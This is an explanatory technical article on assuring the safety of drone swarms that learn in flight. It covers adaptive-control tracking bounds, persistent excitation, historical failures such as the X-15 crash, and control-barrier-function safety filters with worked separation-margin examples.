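# Safety Assurance for Drone Swarms That Learn in Flight

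## How a drone swarm learns in flight, and what has to be assured

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate through local sensing and messages, with no pilot for each vehicle. Engineers build swarms to search disaster sites and inspect places that people cannot safely enter, and for use in war. In most swarms, the controllers are tuned or trained and tested before take-off, then stay fixed during flight. Some newer designs use data from the flight in progress to adjust the parameters of a controller, or of the model that a controller relies on. Engineers call this online learning.

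Drone swarms learn in flight because wind, a draining battery, a heavier payload or air pushed down by a neighbour's rotors changes how a drone moves, and a controller tuned for other conditions copes less well. But tests and proofs from before take-off apply to software that the swarm may stop running within seconds. Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system stays within acceptable limits in use. Its written result is a safety case, a structured argument with its evidence. For a learning swarm, the argument has to cover controllers that do not exist until after take-off.

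Suppose thirty quadrotors (drones with four rotors) search an area for a missing person. The flight lasts 25 minutes, and any two drones must stay at least 1 m apart, centre to centre. Thirty drones make 435 pairs, so 435 distances must stay at 1 m or more throughout the flight. The scenario is invented, but its swarm size is the middle one of the three for which *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) calculates limits on learning (10, 30 and 100 drones).

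### The layers of control

A quadrotor can push only along the axis of its rotors, so it has to tilt before it can move sideways. Autopilots handle this with a chain of controllers, an arrangement called cascaded control. The first controller compares the drone's position with its target position and sets a velocity. The next turns that velocity into an acceleration, which determines how far the drone has to tilt. Later stages calculate the rotation rate needed to reach that tilt, the torque needed to produce that rotation, and the commands for the four motors. *Controller Diagrams*, in the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, shows this as the standard arrangement for multicopters.

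The inner controllers run fastest because a wrong lean can bring a drone down in a fraction of a second, while a position error builds more slowly. In ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, the loops for attitude (the drone's orientation) and rotation run 400 to 800 times a second, velocity control 50 to 100 times and position control 10 to 50 times, according to the code analysis in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). The Crazyflie, a research drone weighing about 27 grams, runs attitude and rotation control 500 times a second and velocity and position control 100 times, according to its manufacturer Bitcraze's guide, *Controllers in the Crazyflie*.

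A swarm needs more layers on top. *SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete control stack, which the team flew indoors with up to six drones. Each drone runs a model predictive controller, which simulates a short stretch of flight ahead and picks the best commands 100 times a second. It sends these to PX4, which handles the layers below. Above the controller, a planner has 100 ms to plan the next 1.2 seconds of flight, and the drone broadcasts that trajectory so that the other drones' planners can avoid it. A delay in one layer affects the next. In the worst case, the predictive controller took 40.4 ms instead of its allotted 10 ms, and PX4 held the old command until a new one arrived.

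Decisions about which drones work together and what the mission needs next are made at a higher level still. For search and rescue, *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, 2026) proposes a cycle of 0.1 to 1 s for coordination within groups and a cycle of 1 to 10 s for strategy.

### Where learning can enter

The lowest entry point is the model of the drone itself. A nominal physical model predicts an acceleration from the current state and command, the drone's sensors and state estimator give the real one, and the difference is the residual:

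a_res = a_measured − a_predicted

Engineers call whatever produces this difference the residual dynamics. Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, train a small neural network to predict it and refit the network every 3 seconds from recent flight data. Adapting a small part of a network can be enough. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), researchers hung 350 g on a quadrotor, increasing its mass by 35%, and let it adapt only 100 parameters, about 1% of its network. It returned to its reference height of 1 m in about 7 seconds, whereas without adaptation it stayed too low.

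Pan and colleagues also penalise large weights in the network, in order to hold down its Lipschitz constant. This is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input, the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every x and y. If L is 5, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.5 at most. Much of the mathematics of learning controllers rests on constants of this kind, because they convert a limit on how far the parameters move into a limit on how far the behaviour moves.

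Learning can also happen in the individual policy, the function that turns what one drone senses into a command. Pan and colleagues retrain theirs every 5 seconds against the updated model. In hovering tests under a large disturbance, the average error was 0.105 m, compared with 1.228 m for the base policy without adaptation. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also let the system raise its own target speed, and its peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. Bychkov instead proposes Hebbian learning, which strengthens or weakens each connection in a drone's neural network according to how active the neurons at its two ends are. It needs no messages from other drones and can run at every control tick.

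The swarm can also learn how to coordinate. A policy uses a numerical summary of each drone's internal state, called an embedding, to decide how the group should act. The policy improves through multi-agent reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a shared reward. Finally, a system can change the settings of the learning rules themselves, such as the coefficients of the Hebbian rule. These changes are rare, but each one alters how every drone learns from then on.

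Over one 25-minute search the changes add up:

| What changes | Interval | Updates per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Residual model (Pan and colleagues) | 3 s | 500 |
| Whole individual policy (Pan and colleagues) | 5 s | 300 |
| Hebbian weights in each drone (Bychkov) | 20 ms | 75,000 |
| Coordination policy (Bychkov) | 2 s | 750 |
| Settings of the learning rules (Bychkov) | 20 s | 75 |

These processes form a feedback loop. In Bychkov's analysis, updating a drone's weights changes its embedding, which changes the inputs to the coordination policy. The policy then sends back a signal that speeds up or slows down further weight updates.

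### What fielded swarms do in 2026

So far the evidence for learning in flight comes from laboratories, and mostly from single drones. Ren and colleagues note that developers typically train policies in simulation and keep them fixed once deployed. The swarm of Toumieh and colleagues adapts only through a scaling factor that corrects for falling battery voltage. Bychkov proposes a swarm that learns at every layer, but so far offers only theorems and worked numbers, and has yet to test it in simulation. Computing power is one obstacle. On the SwarmNxt drones, the network that estimates depth from the cameras already uses 95% of the graphics processor. Ren and colleagues ran their learning on a workstation off the drone, which requires a link that a rescue team in a valley without a network could not count on.

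Swarms in service appear to learn between missions. The fullest public account is in *NATO Drones*, by Fink and Westlake (2026), who help develop the Swarmer software and so have a stake in its reputation. Since April 2024, the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine. It helps determine which drone is best placed to continue a mission, while one operator supervises several drones and decides whether to engage a target. The improvement they describe comes from verified datasets, which Swarmer can use to recognize objects better. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine has given British companies access to battlefield data for similar development work.

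There is little evidence of anything faster. Thomas (2026) writes in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning, which is still some way from using it. *Une startup soutenue par l'OTAN développe des modèles d'IA légers*, an article on Developpez.com, reports that a NATO-backed firm is developing lightweight AI models that run on military drones' hardware, and that the drones can update their algorithms locally, though this could equally mean on the ground between sorties. Armed forces do not publish their firmware, so a swarm that learns in flight could already exist without outsiders knowing.

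### Why checking before take-off is not enough

Ordinary verification assumes a fixed controller. An engineer combines a model of the drone with the controller's formula and proves that no flight from a permitted starting state breaks the safety limits. Once learning changes the controller's parameters, that proof no longer covers the controller in use. The engineer can try to prove the result for a whole region of parameter values, but must then also show that learning never leaves the region, and a region wide enough to be useful may be too wide for the proof to succeed.

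Test results go out of date in the same way. Toumieh and colleagues gave their planner a safety radius of 0.45 m because the worst tracking error they had observed was 0.301 m. If the radius describes a sphere around each drone, it has to cover that error plus half the drone's 0.27 m width. These add up to 0.436 m, which leaves a margin of 14 mm. If learning raised the controller's worst error to 0.35 m, part of the drone would extend outside the sphere at that error, and the planner would not have been adjusted to allow for it.

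Unlike a lone learning drone, each of the thirty drones in the swarm has 29 others in its environment that are also learning. In the notation of *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the expected reward Jᵢ of drone i depends on its own policy πᵢ and on the policies of all the others, so Jᵢ can change even if πᵢ does not. A drone's safety can change in the same way. A searcher whose controller has not changed since launch may be in more danger in minute 20 than in minute 1 because a neighbour has learned to cut corners between search lanes. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when other agents are learning too, the assumption behind the standard convergence proofs for a single learner no longer holds. Drones that learn independently and ignore this effect may never settle, although they add that independent learning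 can work well enough in practice.

Even a swarm that does not learn is hard to verify. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons: the joint state has too many dimensions, the set of drones within communication range keeps changing, and messages arrive late or wrong. Pan and colleagues describe one quadrotor with 15 numbers (position, velocity and a rotation matrix), so thirty quadrotors take 450, far more than exhaustive methods can search.

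Toumieh and colleagues installed the same software on all drones in parallel and used the same parameters throughout. This is sensible maintenance, but it also means that a flaw in either is present in every aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone's controller fails in one flight out of 1,000. If failures were independent, two or more drones in a swarm of thirty would fail together in about one flight out of 2,300, and losing all thirty would be practically impossible. If a cold front that reaches the whole swarm triggers the failures, all thirty fail together in one flight out of 1,000.

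Learning in flight makes the drones somewhat less alike. Bychkov shows that drones with identical starting weights diverge as their sensors give them different experiences, and considers this a gain in robustness, since some drones come to suit particular terrain or light. But the engineer then has thirty controllers to assure instead of one. The drones can still fail from a shared cause, because all thirty run the same learning rule, and a gust front that changes one drone's weights for the worse is likely to reach its neighbours.

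### Four meanings of "bounded"

Researchers who work on learning drones often prove that behaviour is "bounded", and they can mean any of four things by it.

One quantity to assure is tracking error, eᵢ(t) = ‖pᵢ(t) − rᵢ(t)‖, the distance between drone i's position pᵢ(t) and the position rᵢ(t) that its reference trajectory sets for time t. The usual result is an ultimate bound, a limit that the error stays within after some time.

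Another is staying in the safe set, the set of states that satisfy the safety constraint. For the search swarm it is

S = { x : ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ ≥ 1 m for all i ≠ j }

where x collects the states of all thirty drones. By the definition of Garg and colleagues, the swarm is safe if every flight that starts in S remains in S. They class separation as a property of the whole swarm, which nobody can check drone by drone, and they put reference tracking in a separate category altogether, among the good things that should eventually happen. A common tool for enforcing safe sets is the control barrier function, which turns membership of S into a condition on each command.

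A bound can also apply to drift, the amount by which parameters have moved over a stated interval. Bychkov measures drift by the drone whose weights have moved the most, D(t₁, t₂) = maxᵢ ‖wᵢ(t₂) − wᵢ(t₁)‖, where wᵢ are the weights of drone i, and defines similar measures for embeddings and policies. Contracts, which are checkable limits that each component must respect, cap these measures. A bound can also apply to suboptimality, J* − J(π), the reward that the swarm loses by following policy π instead of the best possible policy.

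One of these can fail while others hold, as two drones in neighbouring lanes show. Suppose the lanes are 1.5 m apart, each drone has a proven tracking bound of 0.30 m (about the worst error that Toumieh and colleagues measured), and learning is switched off. Turbulence pushes the left drone 0.30 m to the right and the right drone 0.30 m to the left. Both are within their tracking bound, but they are 0.90 m apart, so the swarm has left its safe set. Drift is zero because no parameter has changed. If the reward counts only the ground searched, suboptimality has hardly changed, since the cameras covered nearly the same strip. Conversely, a steady wind that carries all thirty drones 5 m east violates every tracking bound but leaves all 435 distances between pairs of drones unchanged.

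Wider lanes would prevent the near miss. They need to be 1.60 m wide, which is 1 m plus twice the 0.30 m tracking bound. That figure is right only if the bound is still 0.30 m once the controllers start learning again.

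## Tracking-error bounds for drones that adapt their own controllers

Control engineers use adaptive control to derive tracking-error bounds for drones that learn in flight. An adaptive controller uses flight data to estimate the error in its model and subtracts that estimate from its commands. The remaining tracking error then depends on the model error that the estimate misses.

### From model to correction

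For one drone moving along one axis, the nominal model sets the acceleration equal to the commanded acceleration u. The true acceleration is u + f, where f is the residual.

The controller needs an estimate of that residual, usually f̂ = φ(x)â, where φ(x) is a row of fixed functions of the drone's state x, called basis functions, and â is a column of adjustable weights. If the basis functions are the constant 1 and the speed v, the estimate is â₁ + â₂v.

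The correction subtracts this estimate from the command:

u = a_ref − h₁e − h₂ė − f̂

Here a_ref is the acceleration of the reference trajectory, e is the position error (now with a sign), ė is the velocity error, and h₁ and h₂ are gains. Putting this command into the true dynamics gives

ë = −h₁e − h₂ė + (f − f̂)

which is the equation that Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026), in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, use for a quadrotor's altitude. The last ingredient is the update law, the rule that changes the weights â as data arrive.

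Suppose the estimate is off by a constant 0.5 m/s², and the position gain h₁ is 6 per s². Once the drone has stopped moving relative to its reference, ë and ė are zero, so 6e = 0.5 and the drone stays e = 0.083 m, or about 8 cm, from its reference. An integral term, which accumulates past error, would remove this constant offset, but it reacts slowly when the residual keeps changing.

Doubling h₁ would halve the offset, but higher gains can make the torques change more violently. In a simulation by Colombo and colleagues, raising the gains on position and velocity by a factor of 2.5 nearly doubled how violently the torques changed in the first three seconds, and the drone still missed its 0.1 m tolerance. A better estimate reduces the error without this side effect.

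### Deriving the bound

From here on, e is a vector that stacks position and velocity errors, |e| is its length, and r is the largest possible size of the leftover model error f − f̂. This r is unrelated to the reference position rᵢ. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like number V that is zero when e is zero and positive otherwise. The usual choice is V = eᵀPe with a fixed matrix P.

With a perfect model, a well-designed controller makes V fall at a rate of at least c₁|e|². The leftover error can push V up again, by at most c₂|e|r, where c₂ measures how steeply V rises with e. Together:

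dV/dt ≤ −c₁|e|² + c₂|e|r = −|e| (c₁|e| − c₂r)

When |e| is larger than c₂r/c₁, the bracket is positive and V must fall, but when |e| is smaller, V need not fall. The error therefore settles near c₂r/c₁, and halving r halves this value.

The word "near" hides a factor. States with equal V lie on an ellipse, not a circle, so |e| can grow for a while even as V falls. The limit that the argument really guarantees is

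|e| ≤ √(λmax/λmin) · c₂r/c₁

where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest values that V takes when |e| = 1. Colombo and colleagues prove a theorem of this type for a complete quadrotor, but their proof leaves out the square-root factor. It concludes that the error cannot leave a ball because V is falling on the ball's surface, which does not follow.

In the altitude example with h₁ = 6, h₂ = 4 and r = 0.5, choosing P so that c₁ = 1 gives λmax = 1.21 and λmin = 0.14. The general-purpose choice that Colombo and colleagues suggest, c₂ = 2λmax, gives c₂r/c₁ = 1.2, and the square-root factor raises the bound to 3.6 m. A sharper c₂, which uses the fact that the leftover error acts only on acceleration, lowers the bound to 0.50 m. Solving the equation directly shows that a drone starting on its reference never strays more than 8.5 cm from it, even if the leftover error varies in the worst possible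 way between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s².

All three figures are valid upper bounds. With the 1 m separation, they require lanes of 8.2 m, 2.0 m and 1.17 m. The direct calculation works here because the example is linear and has only two states. For a whole quadrotor, engineers normally have to use the Lyapunov method, and the tightness of the bound then depends heavily on how carefully they choose P and c₂.

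The theorem has two more conditions that a learning drone may not meet. It assumes that the drone stays inside the region where the limit on model error holds, which is part of what a safety engineer wants to prove. It also covers one fixed model at a time and allows only finitely many updates, but a drone that refits its model every 3 seconds for 25 minutes makes its last update just before landing. Finally, the theorem assumes that r is known, though r is hard to estimate in flight.

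So far the evidence comes from simulation. Colombo and colleagues simulated a 1 kg quadrotor under a strong disturbance for 20 seconds. With low gains and no learning, it finished 0.351 m from its reference. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, learned the disturbance from earlier simulated runs and cut the final error to 0.028 m. Adding 350 data points during the run reduced the error only to 0.025 m, so nearly all of the benefit came from the earlier training.

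### Keeping the weights within limits

The Lyapunov argument also produces the update law. Add the error in the weights, ã = â − a, to the energy:

V = eᵀPe + (1/γ) ãᵀã

where a holds the true weights and γ sets the speed of learning. Differentiating V produces a term that mixes e and ã and could have either sign. Engineers choose the update law that cancels it:

dâ/dt = γ φᵀ(bᵀPe)

where b is the column that marks where the residual enters the equations. What is left is dV/dt ≤ −c₁|e|², so the tracking error goes to zero.

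The weight error ã no longer appears in that inequality, so the proof does not show that it goes to zero. Suppose the true residual is 0.5v and a drone flies along a search lane at a steady 2 m/s, where the residual is 1 m/s². The estimates 0.5v, a constant 1, and 3 − v all predict this value exactly, so any of them gives perfect tracking. If the drone then speeds up to 6 m/s, the true residual becomes 3 m/s², the constant estimate is wrong by 2 m/s², and 3 − v is wrong by 6 m/s². With a position gain of 6, these errors correspond to offsets of 33 cm and 1 m, unless the weights adapt fast enough.

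To rule this out, the flight has to supply information about every weight, over and over. The formal condition is persistent excitation: there must be a time window T and a number α > 0 such that

∫ φᵀφ dτ ≥ αI

over every window of length T, where I is the identity matrix. On the steady lane φ is always (1, 2), so the integral contains no information about the combination of weights that separates the three estimates. A drone could wiggle to collect it, at the expense of tracking. Search lanes are long straight lines, so a swarm may reach the turn at the end, where its speed changes, with its weights poorly determined.

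Sensor noise keeps the measured error from ever reaching zero, so the update law keeps changing the weights, and weights that the data do not determine can drift far while tracking still looks good. Projection, one of two standard remedies, confines the weights to a set chosen in advance. The controller removes the outward part of any update that would take them past the set's boundary. If the set is convex and contains the true weights, the proof still holds. However, the resulting limit on behaviour can be weak. If the speed weight may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the estimate at 6 m/s can still be wrong by 12 m/s², equivalent to an offset of 2 m.

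The other remedy is leakage, a term that constantly pulls the weights back towards zero. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, use it in this update law:

dâ/dt = −λâ − Γφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − y) + Γφᵀs

The first term is the leakage, with strength λ. The second corrects the weights when the predicted force φâ differs from the measured force y, and R says how noisy that measurement is. The third responds to s, a combination of position and velocity errors, and Γ is a learning rate that adjusts itself. With leakage, the proof no longer needs persistent excitation. The tracking error shrinks exponentially to a ball whose radius is at most

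C₁|d| + C₂|ε| + C₃(λ|a| + |da/dt|)

taking the largest value over the flight. Here d is what the basis functions cannot represent, ε is the measurement noise, and da/dt is how fast the wind changes. The term λ|a| is the price of leakage, which drags even correct weights towards zero.

### Learned corrections in flight

Before take-off, Neural-Fly trains a neural network to learn the basis functions, using 12 minutes of data from earlier flights in six wind speeds up to 6.1 m/s. In flight the network stays fixed, and the controller adapts only the 12 weights that mix its outputs, 50 times a second on a small onboard computer. O'Connell and colleagues argue that adapting the whole network could give unpredictable outputs and destabilise the drone. *Learning on the Fly* takes that risk by refitting its full residual network every few seconds.

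A 2.6 kg quadrotor with an adaptive controller flew a figure-of-eight in a wind tunnel. In still air its mean tracking error was 2.9 cm, compared with 10.8 cm for a conventional controller with an integral term. At 12.1 m/s, twice the strongest wind in the training data, the errors were 8.7 cm and 21.6 cm. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and winds up to 4.9 m/s, the adaptive controller's mean error was 7.5 cm, about twice its error in a similar wind in the tunnel. These averages over laps don't give the largest momentary error, which lane widths depend on.

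Drones in a swarm also create wind for one another. In *Neural-Swarm* (2020), Shi, Hönig and colleagues trained a network to predict the downwash on a 34 g drone from its neighbours' relative positions and velocities. The drone runs the network in flight but does not update it. Because the controller includes an integral term, the radius of its error ball depends on how fast the prediction error changes, not how large it is, so a constant prediction error causes no lasting tracking error.

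Their tests had drones swap places while passing above and below one another. The network's value depended on what it had seen:

| Largest height error (m) | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned model | 0.094 | 0.139 | 0.209 | 0.314 |
| Network trained on 2 drones | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.294 | no result |
| Network trained on up to 4 drones | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.102 | 0.150 |

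With three or four drones, the network trained on pairs did worse than no network. The stability theorem still applied, since it only requires that the prediction error change at a limited rate, but its bound on the tracking error was larger.

The successor, *Neural-Swarm2* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020), extends the method to drones of two sizes. When a large drone passed over a small one, the median of the worst height error fell from 17 to 7 cm. In a test with sixteen drones flying through interlocking rings, the largest height error of one small drone fell from 15 to 10 cm. Each drone had up to 15 neighbours, although the training data had at most two. This model, too, stays fixed in flight. When the team instead estimated the downwash force live, the drone quickly crashed because the estimate was late and noisy.

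Five years later, Hsieh, Chee and Hsieh (2025), in *Online Adaptation for Flying Quadrotors in Tight Formations*, made live estimation work among close neighbours. They stacked three 10 cm drones vertically and combined a downwash model trained beforehand with L1 adaptation, which predicts the drone's velocity, attributes the difference from the measured velocity to a missing force, and smooths the result. L1 adaptation has no weights to identify, so persistent excitation is not an issue, though smoothing adds delay. Adding adaptation to the trained model cut the middle drone's typical error by 47.9%. Adaptation without the downwash model also beat the trained model, by 28.5%. The equipment may explain part of the contrast with the earlier crashes, because ground computers calculated the commands and sent them to the drones 200 to 400 times a second.

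With gaps of 0.2 m, the middle drone strayed up to 0.179 m vertically and the bottom one up to 0.115 m. These errors add up to more than the gap, but the drones did not collide, so the errors must have occurred at different times or in directions that kept the drones apart. A bound on each drone's error cannot show this. In a large formation, drones in the middle are exposed to airflow from above and below, so the problem is likely to worsen as the swarm grows.

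Not all of the more recent methods learn in flight. Hsieh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight*, train a downwash model on less than 30 seconds of data and keep it fixed. Because the model depends only on positions and velocities, the controller can calculate thrust and tilt directly instead of solving an optimisation problem. This approach reduced average tracking error by 31% in a loop that takes 5 ms. They leave live estimation to future work.

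*Non-Parametric Neuro-Adaptive Formation Control* (Verginis, Xu and Topcu, 2025) gives the strongest theoretical guarantee. Each agent has a pretrained neural network and one gain that adapts in operation, and under the paper's assumptions the formation error converges to zero. The simulations used 5 and 50 agents. But the proof requires vehicles that can produce thrust in any direction, which excludes ordinary quadrotors.

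| Work | Trained before take-off | Changes in flight | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Swarm | Downwash network | No learned part | 2 to 5 drones |
| Neural-Swarm2 | Downwash network | No learned part | 2 to 16 drones |
| Neural-Fly | Wind basis functions | 12 weights | 1 drone |
| Hsieh, Chee and Hsieh | Downwash model | Estimate of missing force | 3 drones |
| Verginis and colleagues | Controller networks | One gain per agent | Simulation, up to 50 agents |
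| Hsieh, Yang and colleagues | Downwash model | No learned part | 2 drones |
| Colombo and colleagues | Disturbance model | Added data points | Simulation, 1 drone |

### Outside the assumptions

By the early 1980s, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's order, roughly how many stages of lag it has. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein, 1985) showed that even a small omission from the designer's model could make these controllers unstable. Its best-known example is a system with one slow lag, whose transfer function is 2/(s + 1), in series with a fast part that the designer leaves out, 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

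A short calculation shows that the fast part makes the loop oscillate with growing amplitude, at 16.1 radians per second, when the feedback gain exceeds about 17. Without the fast part, the system is stable at any gain. An adaptive controller raises its own gain in response to error. Rohrs and colleagues found that a sinusoidal command at certain frequencies, or a persistent disturbance in the measured output at any frequency, including a constant sensor bias, could push the gain up without limit, and so past that threshold.

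Under the rule of Verginis and colleagues, the gain can never decrease. With the setting from their simulations, it grows at 0.5 times the square of the agent's combined error. In their theory the error vanishes, so the growth stops. If noise or gusts held the combined error at 0.3 m/s, the gain would rise by 67 over a 25-minute search. A high gain can destabilize a real drone, which has delays and fast dynamics that simple models leave out. In Neural-Fly's hardware, computing and communication alone added 15 to 30 ms of delay. Projection or leakage would cap the growth, but the cap is safe only if it is below the gain at which the real drone becomes unstable.

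An adaptive aircraft had already broken up in flight. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, carried Honeywell's MH-96 flight control system, which raised its gains until the control loop began to oscillate slightly and then held them there. The system had no stability proof of the modern kind, but the aircraft had completed 64 flights. On 15 November 1967, during the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls. The pilot, Michael Adams, let the heading drift, and after a peak altitude of 81 km the aircraft entered a spin at about Mach 5.

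The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, and said the electrical disturbance had added to the pilot's workload. It did not blame the adaptive gains for the spin. It mainly recommended a heading display for ground controllers and medical screening of pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

The adaptive system contributed to the crash after the aircraft came out of the spin at about 36 km, upside down and diving. As the air thickened, the control surfaces became more effective and the gains needed to fall. Instead, the aircraft began to pitch up and down, and this oscillation kept the gain changer from reducing the pitch gain. Loads beyond 15 g broke the aircraft apart at about 20 km, killing Adams. The gain rule depended on the actuators keeping up with its commands, and they were too slow to do so during the oscillation.

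## Safety filters and the separation margin between drones

Tracking bounds cover one drone at a time, so two drones can both stay within theirs and still come too close. A safety filter constrains the distance between them. It sits between the learned controller and the autopilot, checks each command, and changes it only if the drone would otherwise leave the safe set. The safety argument rests on the filter, so that argument still holds if the learned controller changes every few seconds. But the filter needs a model of how the drone moves, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

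### The barrier condition

The filter starts from a function h of the state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. (It has no connection with the gains h₁ and h₂ above.) The drone stays safe as long as h never drops below zero, and the usual way to ensure this is to limit how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

where k is a positive constant. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, near the edge only slowly, and on the edge not at all. The inequality implies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−kt), so an h that starts at zero or above stays there.

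To turn this into a condition on the command u, engineers write the drone's motion as dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u. By the chain rule dh/dt is then linear in u, and the condition becomes

c·u ≥ q

where the vector c and the number q depend only on the current state. Commands on one side of a line (or plane) satisfy it and the rest do not. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one command that the drone can really carry out satisfies the condition.

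The filter takes the learned controller's command u_L and solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to c·u ≥ q and |u| ≤ u_max

If u_L meets both conditions, the filter passes it on unchanged. If it breaks the barrier condition and the limit u_max plays no part, the solution is

u = u_L + [(q − c·u_L)/‖c‖²] c

With c = (1, 0) and q = 2, a learned command of (0.5, 1) becomes (2, 1). The filter raises the acceleration away from the obstacle to the required 2 m/s² and leaves the sideways acceleration unchanged.

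### Commands that act on acceleration

For a drone at position p relative to the centre of a fixed obstacle, the natural choice is h = ‖p‖² − D², where D is the distance to keep. Its rate of change is 2p·v, which contains the velocity v but no command, because a drone's commands change its acceleration. The command appears only in the second derivative, 2‖v‖² + 2p·u. Engineers therefore apply the barrier condition twice. They define ψ = dh/dt + k₁h and require dψ/dt ≥ −k₂ψ, which expands to

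d²h/dt² + (k₁ + k₂)·dh/dt + k₁k₂·h ≥ 0

This is a higher-order control barrier function, and it is again linear in u. The guarantee now requires the drone to start with ψ ≥ 0 as well as h ≥ 0. A drone that is outside the obstacle but flying towards it too fast meets the second condition but not the first.

Suppose D is 1 m, k₁ and k₂ are both 2 per second, and the drone is 3 m from the centre, flying straight at it. The test ψ ≥ 0 allows a speed of up to 2.67 m/s, and at that speed the condition requires braking at 2.96 m/s². A drone that can brake at only 2.5 m/s² has no command that satisfies the condition, even though it could stop in 1.42 m and has 2 m in which to do so. With these constants, h is therefore not a valid barrier function for this drone. Halving both constants cuts the required braking to 0.74 m/s², but it also lowers the maximum speed allowed at 3 m to 1.33 m/s.

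In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, Rahmadiansah (2026) used the same constants on a simulated quadrotor whose reference path ran through the clearance zones of three round obstacles. Without a filter, the drone followed the path with a root-mean-square error of 0.044 m and went 1.421 m into a clearance zone. With the filter and an acceleration limit of 2.5 m/s², it stayed 0.001 m outside the zones, but the error rose to 0.747 m. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², the filter found no admissible command at 352 time steps. The simulation then used the unfiltered command, clipped to the limit, and the drone went 1.415 m into a zone, deep enough to hit the obstacle. The tracking error in that run was 0.397 m, lower than at any higher limit, so comparing the limits by tracking error alone would favor the run that ended in a collision.

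### How two drones share the duty

In a swarm, every pair of drones has its own h, which gives the search swarm 435 constraints. Each involves the accelerations of both drones:

n·(uᵢ − uⱼ) ≥ qᵢⱼ

where n is the direction from drone j to drone i. Drone i can choose only uᵢ, so the two drones split the right-hand side. Drone i ensures n·uᵢ ≥ w·qᵢⱼ, drone j ensures −n·uⱼ ≥ (1 − w)·qᵢⱼ, and the two conditions add up to the original one.

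*A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each drone half the duty of avoiding a collision. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) divides the duty in proportion to acceleration limits. In its ground experiment, three small robots could accelerate at 2.0 m/s² and a large one at 0.5 m/s², so a small robot took 80% of the duty when it met the large one. The small robots turned aside while the large one kept going. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) also gives unequal robots shares of the duty that add up to one. According to *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019), robots can fix the shares in advance or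 agree on them by radio.

Sharing works only if each drone's assumptions about its neighbour hold. The neighbour must run a filter and do its share, but its learned controller can propose any command. Wang and colleagues also prove that two drones can use different constants in the barrier condition, and argue that a drone can adapt its own constant during operation. A learning system could therefore make a drone bolder or more cautious without breaking the pair's guarantee.

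Their proof still holds if a drone underestimates its neighbour's braking limit, but it does not cover an overestimate. Each drone can therefore start with a low estimate and raise it after seeing the neighbour accelerate harder. Their rule never lowers the estimate, so it may be too high by minute 20 if a draining battery has reduced the neighbour's thrust.

### A separation budget for two drones

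Wang and colleagues build their barrier function from the braking distance:

h = √(2(Bᵢ + Bⱼ)(‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ − D)) − s

where Bᵢ and Bⱼ are the two braking limits, D is the minimum separation and s is the closing speed, the rate at which the distance shrinks. This h is non-negative exactly when the pair can still stop in time, so for a single pair the required braking never exceeds what the drones can deliver.

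A real pair needs more room. If the learned model may be wrong by εᵢ and εⱼ, the drones can count on only Bᵢ − εᵢ and Bⱼ − εⱼ of braking, and during a delay τ they keep closing. The distance at which they must start to brake is then

D + s·τ + s²/(2(Bᵢ + Bⱼ − εᵢ − εⱼ))

Take two drones closing at 4 m/s that can each brake at 3 m/s². With a perfect model they need 16/12 = 1.33 m. If the model may be wrong by 1 m/s² on each drone, they need 16/8 = 2.0 m. A delay of 0.1 s adds 0.4 m and the 1 m minimum comes on top, for a total of 3.4 m. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed:

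| Closing speed | Braking, perfect model | Added for model error | Added for delay | Minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.33 m | 0.17 m | 0.2 m | 1 m | 1.7 m |
| 4 m/s | 1.33 m | 0.67 m | 0.4 m | 1 m | 3.4 m |
| 8 m/s | 5.33 m | 2.67 m | 0.8 m | 1 m | 9.8 m |

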